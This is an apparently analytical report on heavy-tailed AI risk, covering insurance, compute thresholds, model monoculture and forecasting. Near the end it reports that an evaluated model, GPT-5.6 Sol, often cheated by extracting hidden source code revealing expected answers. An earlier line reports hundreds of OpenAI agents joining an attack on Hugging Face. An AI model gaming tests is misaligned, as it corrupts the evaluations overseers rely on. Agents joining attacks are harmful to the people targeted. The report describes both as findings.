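Suppose each policy has one loss a year, with a minimum of \$1,000 and an exponent of 0.7. An insurer with one policy would need about \$1.9 million to survive a year of losses so bad that it is expected only once in 200 years. With 100 policies it would need about \$1.4 billion, or \$14 million per policy. Each policy adds a chance of an enormous loss, and the premiums from the others are far too small to pay for it. Wheatley and colleagues call this a "non-diversification trap", and note that dependence between losses makes it worse.

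Insurers can avoid this problem by limiting what they pay. In the same example, a limit of \$1 million per policy reduces the insurer's average payment to about \$24,000, and pooling independent policies works again. Raising the limit to \$10 million roughly doubles the average payment. The customer still bears any loss above the limit.

Policy limits protect insurers much less when one cause produces many claims, as could happen if many copies of a model share a fault. A million policies with a limit of \$1 million each could cost an insurer up to \$1 trillion. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the underlying models, at least for now. This exclusion protects insurers but leaves customers uninsured against some of the largest losses.

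Premiums are also hard to set when the tail is unknown. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates companies adopting AI and uses a multiplier of 12 to increase losses above a catastrophe threshold. The insurer includes 13% of that multiplier in its price for extreme losses, which makes this part of the premium $1 + 12 \times 0.13 = 2.56$ times as high. Both numbers are fixed in the simulation, so it shows how a market might behave with such a tail but doesn't estimate the tail itself. Real insurers would have to estimate the tail while the technology changed. Trout and colleagues say that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, so insurance claims from a few years ago may involve quite different systems.

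They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than \$50 billion and almost none for larger ones. For those, they suggest funds shared by AI developers, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose money if a disaster occurs) and government support. Henderson and colleagues are less worried about a \$200 billion cyber loss, because five natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more than \$100 billion each. But these figures are total economic losses, and insurers usually pay only part of them. A hurricane in Florida also has little effect on California, as Henderson and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a fault in widely used software can cause claims in both states on the same day.

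## Is the risk from AI concentrated in a few systems?

If a few models use most of the training compute, regulators might cover most of the risk from AI by overseeing the few companies that train them. The argument has four steps:

1. A few models use most of the training compute.
2. Models trained with more compute are more capable.
3. More capable models can do more harm.
4. Overseeing the developers of the largest models therefore covers most of the risk.

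There is good evidence that compute is unequally distributed among models. In 2023, models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest accounted for about 90% of the compute used by notable models, or perhaps 80% after allowing for models missing from the data. But even if capability and harm both rise with compute, how concentrated the risk is depends on how steeply they rise.

Suppose that a model's risk is proportional to its training compute to the power of $\beta$, and that models are equally common in each of five tenfold size classes. The share of risk that comes from the top class is then

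$$\frac{1-10^{-\beta}}{1-10^{-5\beta}}$$

This share is 90% for $\beta = 1$, 69% for $\beta = 0.5$, 30% for $\beta = 0.1$, and 20% if risk doesn't depend on compute at all. Nobody appears to have measured $\beta$, so the concentration of compute alone can't show how concentrated the risk is.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the most careful case for using compute anyway. They say that compute correlates with a model's loss (its average prediction error), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because none of these correlations is perfect. For example, if each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected the four quantities, compute and risk would have a correlation of about 0.51 ($0.8^3$), and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

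Heim and Koessler recommend compute because regulators need a measure that is available early. A developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts, when the model's capabilities can't yet be tested, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Training also costs more as compute increases, so a compute threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a $10^{25}$ FLOP run costs about \$7 million, and for a $10^{26}$ FLOP run about \$70 million.

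In their scheme, crossing the threshold mainly triggers notification, testing and risk assessment, and the test results determine which safeguards the developer needs. They compare this to the EU's rules for online platforms, which require risk assessments from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They also think most AI rules should ignore compute, since biased hiring software, for example, can do harm at any size.

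The filter will become less selective as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the AI-chip computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the \$7 million run of May 2024 would cost about \$3 million now.

### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The best score on a public leaderboard by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. When the essay came out, Hooker headed the research group Cohere For AI, whose parent company, an AI developer, published *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer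 based on the essay.

These examples compare models by parameters rather than compute, and compare newer models with older ones. Heim and Koessler reply that better algorithms only gradually lower the compute needed for a given capability, and that a developer using today's algorithms can't cut compute without losing capability. On this view, compute can still identify the most capable models of a given year. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, points out that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

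More recent data fit that claim less well. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores on its Capabilities Index.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 148.2 |

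GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored at least as well with about an eighth of the estimated compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out five months after Grok 4 and nearly matched its score with less than a hundredth of the estimated compute. The scores have wide, overlapping intervals, and Epoch rates the compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. But even if the estimate for Grok 4 were 30 times too high, Grok 4 would still have used about four times the compute estimated for DeepSeek-V3.2.

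Both open models are also below the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, so a regulator relying on compute alone would have missed two models about as capable as the leading ones of mid-2025. Epoch's table has no compute estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, so outsiders can't check whether the best models still use the most compute.

Hooker suggests a threshold that adjusts to cover a fixed percentile of each year's models, combined with an index of several measures of risk. Using a percentile requires a clear definition of which models count. The top 5% of the 162 notable models that Epoch forecasts for 2030 would be eight, while the top 5% of the models on Hugging Face in 2025 would have been about 94,000.

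### How long a lead lasts

A capability that only a few companies have today may soon be available to anyone. Epoch found that the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, compared with an earlier estimate of three months. The average gap in score was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The lag in months and the gap in score can differ because the best scores rise in jumps.

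The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at cyber attacks. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer attacks on simulated networks. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

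Other evidence suggests a larger gap. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag is almost twice as large on private benchmarks, which developers can't train for as easily, as on public ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber attacks than the strongest closed US models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

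Even a lag of a year would be short for a regulator. Overseeing a few developers can reveal a dangerous capability when it first appears and give others time to prepare. But this oversight can't contain the capability for long, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. AISI describes the lag as a short window in which defenders can act. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

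### Compute spent after training

Training compute does not reflect improvements made to a model after training. Like Heim and Koessler, Hooker cites an estimate that these can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the upper end, a model trained with $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP could match one trained with $10^{26}$. Hooker takes this as a reason to distrust compute thresholds, while Heim and Koessler would allow for it when setting the threshold.

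Running a model for longer on each problem is one such improvement. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests measuring capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. With equal weights, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would be equally capable if it used ten times as much for inference. The right weights are unknown, and the amount of inference depends on the user, so a regulator can't calculate this measure before release. *Beyond Training* reasonably concludes that training compute thresholds are useful for initial screening but not as a complete regulatory system.

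Cheap models make extra inference affordable. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost \$12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost \$0.28. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. If the chance of success on each attempt isn't too low, repeated attempts could make up for using a weaker model.

### From capability to harm

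Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For a chemical plant, these are how toxic the chemicals are, how many people live nearby, and whether they have protection. Capability mostly affects the hazard, so a moderately capable model that millions of people rely on could do more total harm than a far more capable one used by a few researchers.

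More capable models also make fewer mistakes. Heim and Koessler say there is too little data to tell whether this outweighs the greater damage they can do when they fail or someone misuses them. They suggest adding the number of users to compute as a criterion, although developers know that number only after release.

The original argument is therefore strongest for new and dangerous capabilities, which usually appear first in the models of a few well-funded developers. It is much weaker for everyday harms, which depend more on how people use a model.

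### When many services rely on one model

Concentrated use creates a risk of its own, because one fault in a popular model can affect every service built on it. Suppose that 100 services rely on AI models, and that each model has a 1% chance each year of a fault that disables every service using it. On average, one service fails per year, however many models there are. But if the damage is the square of the number of services that fail in the same year, sharing a model makes a large difference:

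| Models in use | HHI | Chance of any failure in a year | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, each used by one service | 0.01 | 63% | 2 |
| 10, each used by ten services | 0.1 | 10% | 11 |
| 1, used by all | 1 | 1% | 100 |

Damage might grow with the square of the number of failed services if services can replace each other, as when patients go to another hospital after one closes. For $n$ services and a fault probability of $q$, the expected damage is $n^2[qH + q^2(1-H)]$, where $H$ is the HHI. When faults are rare, expected damage is nearly proportional to the HHI, so the sizes of the largest market shares matter more here than the tail exponent. If damage instead adds up across services, sharing a model doesn't change the expected total. A shared model could be safer if its developer spends more on testing, but in this example it would need a fault rate about 50 times lower to do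 as little damage as 100 separate models.

Researchers call reliance on one system "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared algorithm can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because its errors coincide. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes these errors as perfectly correlated. Perfect correlation is an upper limit, since services may give the same model different instructions and language models often answer the same question differently.

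### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using several models helps only if they fail on different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

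Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and design. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Services that switch to the best available models may therefore lose some of the protection they expect from using different suppliers.

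Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If about 75% of the models that missed a question independently chose the same tempting option, and the rest split evenly between the other two, pairs of these models would agree about 60% of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that the amount of monoculture researchers find depends on what they count as independence and on which models and questions they include. But the models still share these tempting mistakes, so a service that uses a second model to check the first would miss them. Kim and colleagues' measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both fail.

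*Monoculture Robust Learning* describes earlier work in which many equally accurate models gave conflicting predictions about the same person. A buyer who wants models with independent errors may therefore be able to find them, but would need to compare the models' mistakes as well as their accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 20 language models to score 60 real résumés for 30 jobs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model and job description, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people.

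The results changed when each firm had one job to fill. Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked more when all firms used the same model, because the most highly rated applicants had several offers to choose from. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used one of five recent models from different companies. These models made more correlated errors than randomly chosen ones did, but accuracy can matter more than diversity.

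In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the latter also a co-author of the 2021 paper, argue that people have exaggerated the harm of monoculture. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without a job whether or not firms share an algorithm. They give more weight to the objection that a single algorithm wastes information that several would provide. Combining the algorithms into one could solve that problem, but they doubt that this is practical.

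Their point about jobs doesn't carry over to accidents. When a firm rejects one applicant, someone else gets the job, but the number of people a security flaw in a shared model can harm isn't fixed. They also note that faults are easier to find and correct when every decision comes from one algorithm, which is an advantage in both cases.

Copies of one developer's agents can also fail together. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from another developer, to help defend itself.

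### Should extreme events come first?

Many safety researchers argue that the worst possible events deserve priority. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that works with probability $p$ has $-\log_{10}(1-p)$ nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. If a permanent catastrophe has a constant chance of happening each year, an extra nine cuts that chance by a factor of ten and makes the expected time until the catastrophe ten times longer. They conclude that the returns to extra reliability don't diminish steeply.

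That conclusion depends on how far ahead one looks and on what other dangers exist. Cutting the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1% reduces the risk over a century from about 63% to 10%, while cutting it again to 0.01% reduces the risk only from 10% to 1%. If other dangers carry a combined risk of 0.1% a year, cutting the risk from AI from 0.1% to 0.01% extends the expected time before a catastrophe from 500 years to about 900. Without those dangers, the same cut would extend it tenfold.

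In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that regulators should give more weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits. AI companies don't bear the full cost of the harm they cause to society, and lawmakers tend to ignore risks that look unlikely or are hard to quantify. Kolt also recommends using varied regulatory strategies that are unlikely to fail together.

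Kolt accepts that regulators must also deal with present harms such as biased lending, and that many extreme risks are impossible to forecast reliably. Hooker is more critical of the focus on future dangers. When Hooker wrote in 2024, the US threshold covered no deployed model, although models already in use posed considerable risks. Governments had few technical staff, and Hooker argues that if they assign those staff to future models, they should at least say which risks they have in mind.

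Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, makes the weaker claim that competent risk management must consider rare, severe events. This is hard to dispute. Whether to prioritize those events depends on their expected harm and how much of it a given amount of money can prevent.

### A worked example

Suppose that frequent AI failures cost \$100 million a year in total. There are also ten serious incidents a year, whose losses follow a power law with a minimum of \$1 million and a ceiling of \$100 billion. A regulator has \$10 million to spend. Each million spent on frequent failures removes 20% of the remaining loss, while each million spent on serious incidents removes a fraction $r$. If $x$ million goes to frequent failures and $R$ is the expected loss from serious incidents in millions, the regulator should choose $x$ to minimise

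$$100 \times 0.8^x + R\,(1-r)^{10-x}$$

When it is best to fund both, the last dollar spent on each prevents the same amount of loss. The table shows how much of the \$10 million should go to serious incidents.

| Tail exponent | Expected yearly loss from serious incidents | Best spending if $r$ = 20% | Best spending if $r$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | \$715 million | \$9.4 million | \$4.7 million |
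| 1 | \$115 million | \$5.3 million | nothing |
| 1.5 | \$30 million | \$2.3 million | nothing |

With an exponent of 0.7, serious incidents should get almost half the budget even though they are far harder to prevent. With an exponent of 1, they should get slightly more than half if they are as easy to prevent as frequent failures, but nothing if each million spent on them removes only 1% of the loss. The regulator could follow Kolt's advice and give extra weight to serious incidents. When $r$ is 1%, they would get money only if that weight were more than 2 for an exponent of 1, or about 8 for an exponent of 1.5.

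For an exponent of 0.7, raising the ceiling to \$1 trillion doubles the expected loss and increases the best spending in the last column from \$4.7 million to \$7.7 million, but for an exponent of 1.5 it changes almost nothing. Since nobody has measured the exponent or the ceiling for AI losses, two regulators who agree on everything else could reasonably choose opposite priorities.

Measuring everything in dollars also leaves out Hendrycks and Mazeika's main reason for putting extreme events first, which is that society can't recover from a permanent catastrophe. Some safety work reduces both kinds of harm. Their example is software that detects unusual behaviour, which could catch ordinary faults as well as early signs of a disaster.

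## How should one forecast a quantity with a heavy tail?

A regulator dividing a budget between frequent failures and rare disasters needs to know the expected loss from each. But expected loss is a mean, and the mean is one of the hardest features of a heavy-tailed distribution to estimate. The median and the chance of exceeding a moderately large size are much easier to estimate.

### Why past averages are usually too low

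Under a power law, the mean is six times the minimum when $a = 1.2$ and 11 times when $a = 1.1$. The median is $2^{1/a}$ times the minimum, which is below 2 in both cases. This small change in the exponent nearly doubles the mean but barely changes the median. When $a = 1.1$, about 93% of cases are smaller than the mean. Most values of a wide lognormal also fall below its mean. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) gives an example in which 85% of values fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of it.

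The average of past cases is usually too low because most samples contain too few of the largest values. With $a = 1.1$, about 66% of the mean comes from the top 1% of the distribution, and a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no values from that group. The average of such a sample is typically about five times the minimum, less than half the true mean. Occasionally a sample contains an enormous value that makes its average far too high, so the errors balance out only over many samples.

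More data make the underestimate smaller but not much less common. For an exponent $a$ between 1 and 2, the chance that the sample average falls below the true mean approaches $1/a$ as the sample size $n$ grows, which is 91% for $a = 1.1$. The typical error shrinks as $n^{-(1-1/a)}$. For $a = 1.13$, halving the error takes about 400 times as much data, compared with four times for a normal distribution.

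Taleb and colleagues say that at this exponent it takes $10^{14}$ observations to match the reliability of 30 from a normal distribution. Their figure looks too high, because about four million would be enough if reliability is measured by the average absolute error. No public data set on AI failures is close to either size.

When $a$ is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the sample average does not converge to a finite value. Taleb and colleagues call such quantities "not forecastable" and suggest treating anything with an exponent up to 2.5 the same way in practice. Cirillo repeats this rule in a section of *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field. The rule makes sense for means but not for quantiles. If $a = 0.7$, the next value still has a median of 2.7 times the minimum and a 90% chance of being less than 27 times the minimum.

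### How errors grow with extrapolation

The chance of exceeding 100 times the threshold is 1% if the exponent $a$ is 1 and 0.25% if it is 1.3. At 10,000 times the threshold, the two chances differ by a factor of 16. Estimates of $a$ from small samples are often uncertain by more than 0.3. With 50 values above the threshold and a fitted exponent of 1.15, the 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 1.47.

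| Size relative to the threshold | Chance if $a = 0.83$ | Chance if $a = 1.15$ | Chance if $a = 1.47$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 times | 1 in 7 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 30 |
| Over 100 times | 1 in 46 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 870 |
| Over 10,000 times | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 760,000 |

Even these ranges are too narrow, since they assume that the power law continues beyond the data.

The size that corresponds to a given probability is also hard to estimate. Under a power law, a case exceeds the size $x_{\min}P^{-1/a}$ with probability $P$. If $a = 0.5$, halving $P$ quadruples that size. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, prove that a modest error in $P$ can correspond to an infinite expected error in size. For instance, if a forecaster considers every value of $P$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, the expected size is infinite whenever $a$ is 1 or less. The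 result also holds for forecasters who know more about $P$, if the tail is heavy enough.

Uncertain growth rates can create a heavy tail too. Suppose a quantity grows as $e^{rt}$, where $t$ is time and the rate $r$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/\lambda$. Its size after time $t$ has a power-law tail with exponent $\lambda/t$, so the tail gets heavier the further ahead one forecasts. If $r$ is normal instead, the size is lognormal, and a standard deviation of 0.3 per year in $r$ makes the mean forecast 3.1 times the median after five years.

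### Building in an upper limit

An infinite mean can't be literally right for a quantity with a physical or economic limit. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a way to use the limit even when all the data lie far below it. If $L$ is the minimum and $H$ the upper limit, they transform each value $y$ into

$$\varphi(y) = L - H\ln\frac{H-y}{H-L}$$

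For values far below $H$, the transformation changes almost nothing. As $y$ approaches $H$, $\varphi(y)$ goes to infinity, so the transformed data have no upper limit and the analyst can fit a generalised Pareto distribution to their tail. Reversing the transformation gives a distribution that stays below $H$. Its mean is always finite, and if the fit holds from $L$ upwards it equals

$$L + (H-L)\,e^{s}s^{a}\,\Gamma(1-a,\,s), \quad s = \frac{a\sigma}{H}$$

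where $\sigma$ is the fitted scale and $\Gamma(1-a, s)$ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which most statistical software can calculate. Taleb and Cirillo call this the "shadow mean" because it is not visible in the data.

Data breaches provide an example. Maillart and Sornette's power law had an exponent of 0.7 above 70,000 records. With an assumed limit of a billion records, the mean depends on how the analyst applies the limit:

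| Treatment of the upper limit | Mean records per breach |
|---|---|
| Cut off the power law at the limit and rescale the rest | 2.7 million |
| Taleb and Cirillo's transformation | 3.5 million |
| Count every larger value as exactly a billion | 4.0 million |

Taleb and Cirillo prefer their method to a cutoff because a cutoff makes the density drop abruptly at $H$. They also say a cutoff gives a higher mean, but in this example their formula gives the higher mean when the exponent and scale are the same.

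The exponent matters more than the choice of method. Maillart and Sornette's estimate of the exponent had a margin of error of 0.1, and the shadow mean falls from 7.0 million to 1.9 million as the exponent rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The forecaster also has to choose the upper limit, $H$, because the method doesn't estimate it. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) uses the world's population as the limit for pandemic deaths, which is hard to dispute. For operational losses, Taleb and Cirillo suggest a company's market value. That may work for an AI developer's own losses, but the harm the developer causes to other people could be much larger.

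The shadow values can differ greatly from the sample values. For wars, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) found a shadow standard deviation about three times the sample's.

### Is it worth forecasting such quantities?

The COVID-19 pandemic started an argument about whether forecasts of heavy-tailed quantities are useful. In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) blamed problems including poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting, and thought better methods could fix some of them. Taleb and colleagues objected to predicting a single death toll. They cited an estimated tail exponent below 1 for pandemic deaths, and argued that a single number would describe the risk poorly even if it turned out to be correct.

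They also disagreed about whether to wait for more evidence. Early in the pandemic, Ioannidis had warned against making large decisions without reliable data. Taleb and colleagues replied that more observations of ordinary cases provide little information about the tail, and that delay is dangerous when a disease spreads exponentially. This is a strong argument for early precautions that impose little burden, but a weaker one for those that impose a heavy burden, since false alarms also do harm.

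The two sides were closer on what a forecast should contain. Ioannidis and colleagues also recommend modelling predictive distributions carefully. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), agreed with Taleb that point forecasts are nearly useless, but added that forecasting whole distributions is very hard. Gelman also pointed out that Ioannidis's April 2020 forecast of fewer than 40,000 American deaths that season was poor. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis considered forecasts necessary but unreliable, while Taleb rejected single-valued forecasts as a basis for decisions.

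A related dispute concerns forecasting tournaments, in which people estimate the probabilities of political and economic events. Taleb and colleagues called it a "masquerade" to use these tournaments to assess tail risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments never had that purpose. The organisers chose questions that could be answered soon, about events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions, the winning programme's errors were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'. Tetlock and colleagues conceded that this advantage might shrink towards zero for rarer events, and that nobody had tested it on tail risks.

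They argue, however, that even extreme caution relies on probabilities. A government can't prepare for every imaginable disaster, so it has to judge which ones are too unlikely to matter. Taleb and colleagues limit their precautionary rule to systemic risks that can multiply, such as contagion. This leaves fewer risks to consider, but a government would still have to rank them.

In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues distinguish the probability of a large loss from its expected cost. If $P_K$ is the chance that a loss exceeds $K$, the expected loss from such events is

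$$K P_K + \int_K^\infty P_x\,dx = \frac{a}{a-1}\,K P_K$$

where the last step assumes a power law with $a > 1$. A 1% chance of losing more than \$1 million therefore implies an expected loss of \$20,000 if $a = 2$ and \$110,000 if $a = 1.1$. A heavier tail can even mean fewer losses above $K$ but a higher expected cost.

They conclude from this that skill at predicting $P_K$ provides no information about the expected loss. This is too strong, because for any fixed exponent, doubling $P_K$ doubles the expected loss. A good estimate of $P_K$ is useful but incomplete, and when the exponent is near 1, uncertainty about the exponent can matter much more than uncertainty about $P_K$.

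Tetlock and colleagues accept that tail risks call for different scoring rules and forecasts of whole distributions, and that society should prepare more for systemic disasters. So all three groups favour describing the range of outcomes over predicting one number. They still disagree about whether human judgement can estimate tail probabilities well enough to help, a question better answered by experiments than by probability theory.

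### Making a forecast

Forecasting on a logarithmic scale helps. On that scale, predicting \$1 million when the loss is \$10 million is as large an error as predicting \$10 million when the loss is \$100 million. Averages on this scale are geometric means, which very large values affect less than they affect arithmetic means. For instance, METR uses the geometric mean to average completion times when several people have completed the same task, and estimates that an arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher (METR, 2026).

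The largest case is usually worth forecasting separately. Suppose an insurer expects 100 independent losses next year, each of at least \$1 million, with a tail exponent of 1.2. The table gives three scenarios for the largest loss, each holding the other 99 losses at their expected total.

| | Largest loss at its 5th percentile | At its median | At its 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss | \$19 million | \$63 million | \$550 million |
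| Other 99 losses | \$270 million | \$340 million | \$430 million |
| Total | \$290 million | \$400 million | \$980 million |

The expected total is \$600 million, but a typical year costs about \$400 million. Most of the difference between a typical year and a very bad one comes from a single loss. A useful forecast would give the range from a typical year to a very bad one, along with the 2.5% chance that at least one loss exceeds \$1 billion. Kumar and Manning's forecasts of the number of models above a compute threshold also give 90% intervals.

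Banks often fit separate distributions to small and large losses. Halperin (2017), in *Keep It Real*, found that the total annual loss a bank should exceed only once in 1,000 years hardly depends on the distribution of small losses. For large losses, a power law and a lognormal fitted about equally well in most categories, so the data gave little reason to choose one over the other.

In that situation, a forecaster can give each distribution a weight and average their probabilities. For the lognormal and power law with the same 80/20 split, giving the power law a weight of only 10% makes the chance of a value over 10,000 times the median about 1 in 860,000, more than 50 times the chance under the lognormal alone. Far into the tail, the heaviest plausible distribution accounts for most of the averaged probability, even with a small weight. The same applies to forecasts of rare model behaviour,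 which usually assume a single shape for the tail.

If the mixture's mean is infinite, the forecaster should state an upper limit and show how the expected loss changes with it, or report only quantiles and probabilities.

### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score, which tournaments commonly use, hardly penalises errors about rare events. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who gives it 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and one who gives it 0.01% has 0.0100, only 1% worse.

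The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. In the same example, the expected scores are 0.056 and 0.092, so the second forecaster does about 65% worse. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this kind of score for tail risks because it heavily penalizes forecasters who dismiss an event that then happens. The penalty is infinite if they gave the event a probability of zero.

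Both rules work for a single threshold, but a forecast of a loss should cover many. One can score the probability density the forecaster gave to the actual loss, or add up the Brier scores over all thresholds, preferably with losses on a logarithmic scale. On the original scale, a few enormous losses can dominate a forecaster's average score, and the summed score is infinite for any forecast with a tail exponent of 0.5 or less.

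Even a good scoring rule needs many forecasts to identify the better forecaster. If the annual risk of a disaster is 1%, there is an 82% chance that none will occur in 20 years, and a forecaster who said 0.01% each year would then score better than one who correctly said 1%. Scoring only the years with a disaster would be worse, because it rewards anyone who always predicts one.

An outcome below a forecast's upper bound does not by itself show that the forecast was bad, because a 95% upper bound should exceed the outcome 19 times out of 20. Gelman describes a columnist who criticised the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson because earlier epidemics had killed fewer people than the upper bounds of Ferguson's forecasts. Forecasters should also state what response they assume, because some forecasts prompt people to act and so prevent the outcome.

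### A time horizon of 71 hours

In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated on the tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
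| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

At 167 working hours a month, 11,400 hours is nearly six years of work. The upper end of that interval is 160 times the estimate, while the estimate is less than six times the lower end, so the interval is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale.

The reason probably lies in the curve that METR fits to the results. If $h$ is the time horizon, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

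$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}, \quad \text{so} \quad h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon is 19 hours if $\beta = 1$, 44 hours if $\beta = 0.5$, 237 hours if $\beta = 0.25$ and about 7,000 hours if $\beta = 0.125$. Only successes and failures on long tasks can show how flat the curve is, and discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative ones.

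The 71-hour estimate is itself an extrapolation. According to a March analysis by METR (2026), none of the roughly 230 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so the data hardly constrain the curve beyond that length.

A wide interval like this describes uncertainty about one fixed number and isn't evidence of a heavy-tailed population. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. The upper end doesn't mean that one model in 40 has a horizon above 11,400 hours, or that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes has one. With cyber losses, by contrast, a forecaster who knew the distribution exactly would still be very unsure about the size of the next loss.

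More long tasks could therefore narrow the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol until little uncertainty remained. When METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. More records of cyber losses would improve the estimate of the exponent, but the next loss could still be tiny or enormous.

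If the discarded attempts were no harder for the model than the others, the horizon is probably above 13 hours. The data do not support a more precise claim, and METR considers none of its three estimates robust. The treatment of cheating changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and neither interval includes that uncertainty.

A forecaster should also use evidence outside the test. In March, METR's highest estimate was about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons double every four months, the leading model in June would have had a horizon of about 20 hours, which lies within both intervals. METR likewise used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. A median near 20 hours with a long upper tail would therefore be a more reasonable forecast than 71 hours.

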